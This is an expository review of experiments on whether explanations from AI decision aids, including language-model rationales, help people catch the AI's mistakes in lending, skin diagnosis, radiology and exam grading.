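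People may accept reasons without weighing them. In 2019 Eiband and colleagues tested this with an app that recommended meals. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information. An equivalent in lending would be "the system refused this application because its calculation gave a low result". Participants reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations. The study had only 30 participants, and reported trust is a poor guide to what people do, so it is more useful as a warning to researchers than as an estimate. The warning is that a study comparing an explanation with none can't show whether people responded to the explanation's content or only to its presence.

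In a randomised study published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians had to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model's help, they were right 73.0% of the time. For some patients they saw predictions from an ordinary model, and for others they saw predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model with a strong tendency to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

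| Model | Change in accuracy, prediction only | Change in accuracy, prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model hurt clinicians far more than the ordinary one helped them, and the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost. That recovery wasn't statistically significant. Plausible values ran from almost three points worse to about seven points better, so the trial doesn't prove that heat maps are useless against a biased model. But even a recovery of about seven points would have left clinicians worse off than with no model. Because the clinicians worked with both a good model and a bad one, the trial comes closer to testing a safeguard than a study that reports one overall score.

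### What the pooled studies say

Single experiments differ in their tasks, models and participants, and anyone can find a few that support either side. A meta-analysis combines the results of many. To do this it needs a common unit, because a gain of five percentage points may be large on one task and trivial on another. The usual unit is the standardised mean difference:

SMD = (average score in one group − average score in the other) / standard deviation of individual scores

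The standard deviation measures how widely people within a group differ. The officers in the invented experiment decided 76 files correctly with explanations and 70 without. If the standard deviation was 10 files, the SMD is 6/10 = 0.6. If officers differed twice as much, the same gain would give 0.3. Researchers often call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, though these labels don't measure practical importance.

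*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) could include only nine articles, one of them by Bansal and colleagues. People who had an AI with explanations did better than people without help, with a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.59. Their SMD relative to people who had the AI without explanations was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so adding explanations could have a useful benefit or do modest harm.

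*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers three times as many articles, which report 33 studies. It includes only experiments in which different people saw different kinds of help and every decision was either right or wrong, so it leaves out tasks like estimating apartment prices. The comparison with no help covered about 4,600 participants, and the comparison with an AI alone covered about 7,700.

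| Comparison | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person using an AI with explanations outperforms a randomly chosen person without help about 64% of the time. An SMD of 0.09 means that someone who also gets explanations outperforms someone who gets only the AI's predictions about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the benefit in the first row therefore seems to come from the predictions. A company that compares people using its explained system with people working unaided could truthfully report a moderate gain, though the explanations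 may have contributed almost nothing.

The last two rows suggest that even 0.09 is too high. Haag rated each study for problems such as unclear assignment of participants to groups, or excluding participants after assignment. The four studies at high risk of bias reported much larger benefits than the 17 at low risk. Without those four, the SMD was 0.07 and no longer significant. The ratings were lenient in one respect, because a study could still count as low-risk if its only fault was that the researchers hadn't published their plan in advance. However, a standard test found no sign that researchers had held back unfavourable results.

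The results also differed by type of explanation, but the differences were not statistically significant. Compared with an AI alone, the SMD was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Haag concludes that the type of explanation doesn't systematically affect performance. That is a little too strong, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Still, the comparison does not support a confident claim that one of these types is better for users in general. Haag suspects that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more, and cites single studies in support, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

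### What accuracy leaves out

Both meta-analyses measure accuracy, which rose in the invented experiment even though the officers caught fewer errors. If a model is right in a share p of cases, and explanations change the share of right outputs that people accept by ΔH and the share of wrong outputs that they accept by ΔF, then

change in accuracy = pΔH − (1 − p)ΔF

If the standard deviation is 10 files, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of about one file in 100. Suppose the model is right in 80 of those 100 files. Officers could gain that one file by catching one more of the model's 20 mistakes and otherwise behaving as before, or by accepting eight more right outputs and seven more wrong ones. Haag's measure would be the same in both cases.

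An SMD of zero is just as ambiguous, so a meta-analysis of scrutiny would have to pool acceptance of correct outputs separately from acceptance of wrong ones. Haag could not check whether the AI's accuracy influenced the results, because most studies did not report such features or were too similar. Haag also lists trust calibration, decision time and long-term learning among the outcomes that accuracy does not measure.

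The pooled results are therefore fairly good evidence about accuracy, which is a narrower question than whether explanations make users more critical. On average, adding a feature attribution, an example or a counterfactual to a prediction barely changes how many decisions people get right. Anyone who claims that explanations make people much better at catching errors has to explain why accuracy improves so little.

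### Who gained and who lost in recent studies

Some newer experiments report results separately for right and wrong outputs. In one of them, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, after eight practice applications with feedback. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it was right about 83% of the time on test data. One group saw only the applications, and another also saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. Four more groups saw all of this plus one type of explanation each: similar past applicants, Shapley values, an if-then rule or counterfactuals.

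Cau and Spano expected Shapley values to help most, but people who saw them were not significantly more accurate. The result for counterfactuals was slightly closer to significance, and the groups did not differ significantly when compared directly.

The results for individual applications are more worrying. On average, people who saw the model's predictions followed 69% of the right ones and 77% of the wrong ones. They decided about 52% of the cases correctly, while someone who accepted every prediction would have been right in five of the eight, or 62.5%. Their sensitivity (d′) to whether a prediction was right was about −0.2, slightly worse than guessing.

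The choice of applications partly explains this. The odds that participants followed the model more than tripled when it reported high confidence. But Cau and Spano had picked applications for which the model was right in two of four high-confidence cases and three of four low-confidence ones, so anyone who relied on the stated confidence was bound to do badly. The participants also had little experience with loans, which makes these results weaker evidence about trained officers. Still, most participants saw explanations, and these did not stop them from trusting a misleading confidence figure.

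In exploratory tests, people who saw counterfactuals were more accurate overall, but this advantage largely vanished when the model was right. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals sometimes confuse people when the prediction is correct. Another reading seems to fit their coefficients better. There were only two possible answers, so higher accuracy on the model's wrong predictions means that people rejected more of them, while still accepting about as many of the right ones. That would be a gain in scrutiny, and it came from the explanations that participants found harder to understand than Shapley values. But these tests came after the planned ones had found nothing, and eight applications are too few to settle the question.

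People might also differ in how much they benefit from an explanation. Cau and Spano found no difference in accuracy or perceived effort between people who scored high and low on "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In a second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from 146 people in the loan study and 96 in a study of job applications. They compared attributions for the case at hand with "model-centric" explanations, which describe rules or the model's general behaviour.

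When the model was right, people shown attributions accepted its answer more often. When it was wrong and had low confidence, attributions made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the mistake, and people with a high need for cognition more likely to. This may be because people who like to think look harder at an explanation and find a way to make sense of it, even when it supports a wrong answer. If so, detailed explanations could make the most diligent loan officers easier to mislead.

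It's too early to design software around this result. The second finding rests on 133 decisions across four combinations of person type and explanation type, and it barely reached statistical significance. No group saw predictions alone, so we can't tell whether the diligent people would have done better without any explanation. The two types of explanation also weren't clearly distinct, since the if-then rules in the loan study explained one application at a time, much as the attributions did.

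Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), studied why people follow wrong advice. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. All the participants had help from a model, and 102 of them also saw Shapley values for a few of the car's features. The model seldom made mistakes, so the researchers altered some of its input data to produce clear ones. They then counted how often people switched from a right answer to the model's wrong one, and how often they switched from a wrong answer to the model's right one.

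People who saw explanations found the model more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were directly less likely to give up a right answer. But these people also thought the model more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both views were associated with giving up right answers more often. The explanations therefore seemed to both encourage and discourage checking. There was no similar pattern when the model was right, so explanations did not clearly help people correct their own mistakes.

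The part about responsibility would matter to a lender. An officer who reads "low income, missed payment" beside a score may feel that the model has justified the refusal and is responsible for it, although the lender employs him to make that judgement. However, Matschak and colleagues assigned only the explanations at random. They asked about transparency, trust and responsibility after the twelve tasks, so people who had often followed the model might have said it was competent in order to justify their choices. Testing their account would require changing people's sense of responsibility directly, for example by telling half the officers that they will have to defend each decision.

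## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Heat maps and lists of Shapley values take some effort to read, which may be one reason they have changed people's decisions so little. Language models can give reasons in fluent sentences. Researchers have run far fewer experiments on written explanations than on feature attributions, but some of these experiments have separate results for how people treated right and wrong outputs. Those results are better evidence of whether people scrutinize outputs than the pooled accuracy figures.

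### Lay people judging moles

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. Each participant judged twelve photographs, both with and without help from an image model the researchers had trained. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

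One group saw only the model's diagnosis and its confidence. Other groups saw the diagnosis with a heat map, with similar photographs, or with a short text by GPT-4V, a language model that can also read images. The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and their own model's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added to people's accuracy, or took away from it.

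| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All twelve photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats come in the same order in every column. Formats that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong, as we would expect if the formats differed mainly in how strongly they persuaded people to follow the AI.

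We can check this with the sensitivity measure d′. Without help, people were right about 70% of the time. If that rate was the same whether or not the AI was right, people with written explanations accepted about 83% of the right diagnoses and 51% of the wrong ones, and people with the bare diagnosis accepted 78% and 45%. Both give a d′ of about 0.9. The photographs the AI got wrong were probably harder for people too. If people were right about only half of those without help, d′ falls to about 0.57 with the explanations and 0.55 with the bare diagnosis. So the explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI, but no better or worse at recognising its mistakes.

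One example shows why the mistakes were hard to catch. The model called an abnormal but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of it didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was irregular. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V's texts rarely contained invented signs but often cited signs that were unclear or only partly present. A participant who carefully compared the text with the photograph could have found support for it and still reached the wrong answer.

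People also seemed to pay little attention to the quality of the text. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, poor written explanations still improved people's accuracy more than poor heat maps or poorly chosen photographs did. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology report *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

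### How accurate the AI has to be

Compared with the bare diagnosis, the written explanation gained people 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost them 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, then

net gain from the text = 4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

which is zero at p = 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. Above that accuracy, people with the text get more cases right than people with only the diagnosis.

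However, people do better with no help than with an AI that is right 58% of the time. By the same calculation, the AI must be right more than about 63% of the time for the bare diagnosis to help, and more than about 61% for the diagnosis with text. At 60%, then, people do better with the explanation than with the bare diagnosis, but they would do better still with no help. Whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth consulting, the text improves people's average accuracy, so a developer who measured only accuracy would always include it.

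Accuracy treats all mistakes as equal, which is hard to defend when one of them is missing a cancer. With an AI that is right 83% of the time, the text leads people to accept 4.0 more right diagnoses and 1.1 more wrong ones in every 100 photographs. The text is therefore no longer worthwhile if accepting a wrong diagnosis does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Someone who wrongly believes her melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor until it has spread, whereas a false alarm about a harmless mole takes up an afternoon. Most of the improvement from the AI was in recognising harmless moles, so it mainly spared people false alarms.

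These break-even points are rough. They assume that people would treat right and wrong diagnoses in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, but someone who kept seeing mistakes would probably become more careful. Each participant saw only two wrong diagnoses. The extra harm from the text was only just statistically significant, and the groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly.

### Doctors with the same kinds of help

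Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had six years of experience on average. The doctors had a much harder task than the lay people. They saw photographs of many skin diseases, including eczema and the rash of Lyme disease, and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the doctors' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points.

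The written explanation was the least useful format for the doctors. They gained 25.8 points when shown only the diagnosis and 17.7 when it came with a written explanation, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Wrong diagnoses barely affected their accuracy in any group, so Xu and colleagues describe the doctors as resilient to the AI's mistakes.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A doctor who gets about one case in nine right without help has very little accuracy to lose. The doctors also answered in free text, so one who was about to write a wrong diagnosis could copy a different wrong one from the AI without becoming less accurate. The lay people had only two possible answers, so their accuracy showed whether they had followed a wrong diagnosis. To show resistance to bad advice, the researchers would have to count how often the doctors adopted the AI's wrong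 diagnosis.

Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. After allowing for other differences, they followed the AI more closely than the doctors did. The written explanations may also have helped the doctors judge their own accuracy. With them, doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). This would be valuable in practice, because a doctor who knows she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

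The doctors would also have done better by relying more on the AI. With its help, their first choice was right in about a third of cases, and the right diagnosis was among their three suggestions in about 60%. If they had copied the AI's diagnosis, they would have been right in about four-fifths. Many doctors apparently noted the AI's suggestion but ranked something else above it. Experienced doctors who are this cautious about AI advice avoid some of its mistakes but lose much of its benefit.

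### Seeing the AI's diagnosis first

In both experiments, half of the groups had to make their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then looked at the photograph again with the diagnosis hidden and gave a final answer. The order made no difference to final accuracy for either lay people or doctors.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless think that seeing the AI's output first makes people more deferential. They counted a participant as deferential if that person was wrong on every case the AI got wrong. Showing the output first raised the share of deferential participants by 8.4 percentage points among the public, which was not significant, and by 19 points among doctors given written explanations.

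This is a poor measure of deference, particularly for the doctors. Someone who ignored the AI but misdiagnosed the cases it got wrong would count as deferential. If doctors get 11.5% of cases right by themselves and see two or three on which the AI is wrong, about three-quarters of them would count as deferential even if they ignored its advice. The measure also makes it less surprising that the deferential lay people had done worse without help (65.8% right, against 72.5% for the others), since people with little skill are more likely to misdiagnose the cases the AI gets wrong anyway.

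The authors seem to have become more cautious. The abstract of the 2025 version states that showing the AI's answer first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, but the abstract published in *Nature Medicine*, which Stanford University's *All Publications* reproduces, says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

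The most favourable result for written explanations comes from a study of specialists, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 American radiologists each typed in diagnoses for twenty cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, using a short description and at least one scan per case. A control group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

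| Advice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | How often the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | +5.0 points | 75% |
| Five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points | 65% (first on the list) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who had it did 7.2 points better than those with the short answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the AI's errors.

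The difference in accuracy doesn't by itself show how much the explanation helped, because the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also got better advice. Asking a language model to reason in steps can change its answer as well as how it presents that answer. The step-by-step version was right in sixteen of the twenty cases and the short version in fifteen. A radiologist who copied every diagnosis would gain five points from that extra case. Radiologists don't copy everything, though. If right advice makes a right diagnosis 50 points more likely than wrong advice does, the extra case would account for 2.5 points of the 7.2-point difference. That would leave 4.7 points for the explanation, with an interval that easily includes zero. The list of five diagnoses was at an even bigger disadvantage, because its first suggestion was right in only thirteen cases.

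The short answer averaged 63 words and could include a brief reason, while the step-by-step version averaged 189. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with a long one, and probably understates the effect of giving an explanation rather than none.

Spitzer and colleagues checked whether other differences between the groups could explain the result. After they adjusted for factors including the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the advantage of the step-by-step explanation over the short answer was 7.0 points and no longer significant (P = 0.081). The paper gives the same estimate and interval for a second comparison, so one of them may be an error. When they instead adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage was only 2.5 points. That figure is hard to interpret because step-by-step explanations are naturally longer and may work by making radiologists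 spend more time on the case. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect they wanted to measure.

There is reasonable evidence that radiologists do better with a system that reasons in steps, but much weaker evidence that they do better because they read the steps. To test this, researchers could give every radiologist the same diagnoses and show the reasoning to only half of them.

### Exam answers that readers cannot check

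Palod and colleagues chose questions that participants would find hard to answer themselves. They recruited secondary-school graduates online and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Each participant saw eight answers, four of them right, and earned a bonus for each one they correctly judged as right or wrong. About 25 people saw each format. The sensitivity in the last column can be calculated from the other two figures.

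| What readers saw with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

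According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People who read the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost the same share of wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who read both sides, and their sensitivity was slightly higher. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but by less.

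Palod and colleagues also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. The researchers suggest that these people knew too little to judge an answer without more information. That seems likely, but the result also means that every kind of explanation helped a little on the paper's main measure.

Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest when people read arguments on both sides, 7 points below the answer alone. Only the one-sided argument raised it clearly above that baseline. But each percentage is based on roughly a hundred judgements, and even if these were all independent, the margin of error on the 7-point difference would be about 14 points either way. For wrong answers, the experiment can show at most that no format had a very large effect. People who read the full trace accepted more right answers,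 and this increase is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. They called the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases and the full trace in 56.5%. When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted about a third of the answers and judged two-thirds correctly, a higher share than when they found it helpful. A messy trace may have made them suspect that the answer was wrong. Another model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, only to defend the answer, so readers would see less of the hesitation that might have made them suspicious.

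### Planted mistakes and a confident tone

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice faults in the reasoning itself. The researchers showed each of 800 online workers a picture with a short description of a social situation, a language model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. They had altered some of the explanations by leaving out an important step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. They then asked the workers whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

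People reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the explanations that had no errors. Omissions are harder to notice than errors in what is written, and some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating. But missing steps were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined explanations from six models that had not been altered.

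A loan officer would face the same difficulty. Suppose a language model writes that the applicant's low income and recent missed payment make repayment unlikely. The officer can confirm both facts in the file. But the explanation is flawed because it omits her return from parental leave, and nothing in the text would prompt him to think of it.

Park and colleagues also varied the wording. Readers reported an error in 50% of explanations with cautious phrases such as "might" or "perhaps", and in 40.5% of those with phrases such as "definitely" or "without doubt". Their trust in the system was almost the same in both cases. These averages seem to include explanations without errors, so part of the drop could come from readers raising fewer objections of any kind, including mistaken ones. Still, a confident tone didn't encourage people to look for mistakes. The six models used words of certainty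 more often than words of doubt.

People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a flawless explanation. This fits the idea that readers who agree with a conclusion don't examine the reasons. The causation could also run the other way, since finding a contradiction is a good reason to reject the verdict. The experiment asked everyone directly whether there was an error, which few chatbots do, so people reading an explanation for their own purposes would probably notice fewer errors.

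### Explanations of the wrong case

If people respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content, an explanation of a different case should work nearly as well as the right one. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but with language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each turned Shapley values into short explanations of a model's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. The same two models then judged how far off each forecast was.

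The judges were right 45.0% of the time without a written explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with one written for a different week. These differences are well within chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right explanation and to 3.90 with the wrong one. Both increases were small, and only the first was statistically significant. The judges gave no sign of noticing that an explanation described another week, although they had the correct figures.

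In another test, Lukassen and colleagues tampered with the forecasting model's inputs, so that past electricity use looked too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. They then checked whether the judges would flag the resulting forecasts as unreliable. The judges caught 30% of these forecasts without a written explanation, but only 15% with one. Lukassen and colleagues attribute the drop to the explanations giving plausible accounts of inputs that made no sense.

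The text also made the judges more likely to accept forecasts based on untouched data. They correctly accepted 95.0% of these without the text and 98.3% with it. Their d′ was about 1.1 in both cases, so, as with the lay people judging moles, the text made them readier to accept all forecasts but hardly changed their ability to tell good ones from bad. The text was still harmful, because with it the judges caught only half as many bad forecasts and accepted only slightly more good ones.

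The judges in this experiment were two language models, not people, and they were judging texts in a style they had produced themselves, so the experiment is mainly a reason to repeat it with human readers. Future studies of written explanations should include an explanation written for the wrong case, much as the small study of meal recommendations included empty reasons.

### Why the results differ

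Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments comes from differences in how often the AI was right. Xu and colleagues used an AI that was right 83% of the time and reported that written explanations improved lay people's accuracy more than any other format. If the same people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, as in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, written explanations would have lowered their accuracy by about 4 points and the diagnosis alone by 3, and the reported result would have been that explanations do harm.

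The reverse happens with arguments for and against an answer. When the AI was right 50% of the time, people who read these arguments judged answers as well as people who read full traces. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people who read traces would judge about 72% of answers correctly, and people who read both sides about 66%. Someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. This is awkward for anyone designing a safeguard, because the formats that make people more cautious look worst on accuracy when the AI is good, which is also when people are least likely to expect a mistake.

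Expertise also matters, though the results don't divide neatly into resistant experts and misled novices. The radiologists did best with the longest chain of reasoning, while the primary care doctors did best with no explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were on average somewhat more accurate with explanations (82.7%) than with the AI's predictions alone (79.9%), but only 34 of them improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

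The effect of an explanation seems to depend on whether the reader knows enough about the case to test the reasons. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows growths in the liver can look at the liver on the scan, and she knows which other diseases would produce the same picture. A primary care doctor who rarely sees a particular rash may not know which other diseases look like it, despite having a medical degree, and a member of the public can neither check the finding nor name the alternatives. Xu explains his results in a similar way in the Columbia article. An expert can weigh an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced reader the explanation may become part of the evidence.

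The exam study had a similar result for problems that people said they already knew how to solve. People who saw only the answer judged 80% of these answers correctly, compared with 61.5% for people who read arguments on both sides. For problems that people said they couldn't solve, the figures were 46.7% for the answer alone and 56.7% for both sides. The groups were small, and people decided for themselves which problems they could solve. But an explanation can plausibly distract someone who could have checked the answer directly, just as the visible weights seem to have distracted people from the odd apartments.

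## What makes people check an output

A loan officer who doubts a score can open the file, compare the income with the payslips or ring the applicant. All of these take time, and he will usually find that the score was reasonable. Whether he checks depends on how much time and effort it takes and what he gains from it.

### What a check costs and what it is worth

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) attribute overreliance to habits of thought. They argue that weighing every explanation is tiring, so people form a general opinion of the AI's competence and follow or ignore it on that basis. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) see overreliance as more of a choice, in which people compare the effort of doing the task or checking the AI's answer with the ease of accepting it. For example,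 few people send their boss an automatically suggested reply to an important email, because a mistake would matter.

In a simplified form, checking is worth the trouble when

e × r × S > c

where e is the chance that the output is wrong, r is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, S is what the person loses by letting a mistake through, and c is the effort of checking.

Suppose the officer's model is wrong in 20 of every 100 files, and a check takes four minutes and finds half of the mistakes. Checking 100 files takes 400 minutes and finds 10 mistakes, or one every 40 minutes. If the lender buys a better model that is wrong in only 5 files, he finds one mistake every 160 minutes and has more reason to stop looking. With the original model, an explanation that shortened the check to one minute, while he still found half of the mistakes, would let him find one every 10 minutes. But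 if the explanation never reveals a mistake, he will find none, however quickly he can read it.

S is also the officer's own loss, and the applicant's may be much larger. If he wrongly refuses her, she goes without the loan, and he will probably never find out. Explanations can make checking easier or more revealing, but they don't give him a stake in the result.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to copy the AI's wrong answers on harder mazes, but not on easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow, and people copied fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for being right. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on those for harder mazes.

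Many of the disappointing results with explanations could be due to explanations that save the reader no effort. Reading an argument for an exam answer takes about as much effort as working out the answer, and adding up the calories of each ingredient in a photograph is as much work as guessing the total. The maze studies show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but a maze is close to an ideal case for this.

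### Answers that a reader can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without more information, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the route, she can follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall, which is quicker than solving the maze because she doesn't have to try every turning. If the line does cross a wall, there may still be another way through.

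A medical rationale, by contrast, can be accurate without showing whether the diagnosis is right. A chatbot might tell the woman with the rash that she has ringworm because the patch is round with a raised edge. She can look at her arm and confirm both, but some forms of eczema are round too, so she still doesn't know whether she has ringworm. A doctor could look for fungus in a scraping of the skin, and a better-worded rationale can't replace that test. Feature attributions have the same weakness. They describe how the model reached its output, and an officer who confirms that the applicant's income is low still doesn't know whether she would repay.

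Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where they did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves when the results were already known. The five tasks with verifiable answers also tend to be puzzles and factual questions, so the kind of task might explain some of the difference.

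They conclude that faithfulness hardly matters for decisions of this kind, which conflicts with much of the research on explanation methods. A correct route through the maze is just as useful for checking the answer if another program drew it. That seems right for a user with an answer to verify, but it doesn't apply to the refused applicant, who wants to know what the lender actually did.

Nobody can verify a prediction about the next three years of someone's finances, so lending decisions are among the harder ones to check. But a loan officer can verify the records behind the score. If the explanation includes a missed payment, its date and the credit bureau that reported it, he can ask the applicant for a bank statement. The statement would expose a false entry, but it wouldn't help him with a model that weighs true facts badly.

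### How long people look at explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that explanations can get very little attention. They asked people to predict whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. The 283 people in their analysis each judged 15 students, deciding once before and once after seeing the AI's suggestion. Most participants also saw an explanation. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

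These people weren't careless about the task, since they did about as well as volunteers in an earlier laboratory study. In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with everyone's first answer, and across the whole study people spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. This is sensible by the cost-benefit account, because someone who already has an answer gains little by reading reasons for it. But mistakes shared by the person and the AI then get the least attention. An officer who takes the applicant's low income at face value will agree with a model that does the same and have no reason to read its explanation.

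Reading more didn't reliably improve people's judgement. With a text explanation, people took about four times as long over their second decision as they did with none. Among those with no experience of AI, the texts persuaded 77% to correct a wrong first answer and 73% to abandon a right one. Across all formats the figures were 48% and 34%, so people could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Spillner and colleagues had planned a different analysis and looked for these patterns afterwards, so the comparisons between small groups are only suggestive.

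### Deciding first, or waiting

When people don't engage with explanations on their own, designers can try to make them. Buçinca and colleagues borrowed the idea of a cognitive forcing function from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others faced one of three obstacles: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

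People who faced the obstacles followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw everything at once, although they still followed some that left them worse off than with no AI. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, the obstacles also made people follow fewer right suggestions, so the gain seems to come at least partly from general scepticism. Buçinca and colleagues also found that the obstacles helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, and that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance.

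Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also make people less willing to change their minds. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, each doubling of the time someone spent on a first decision cut the odds of changing it by about 18%. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, where lay people and doctors judged skin conditions, final accuracy was the same whether people decided before or after seeing the AI's answer.

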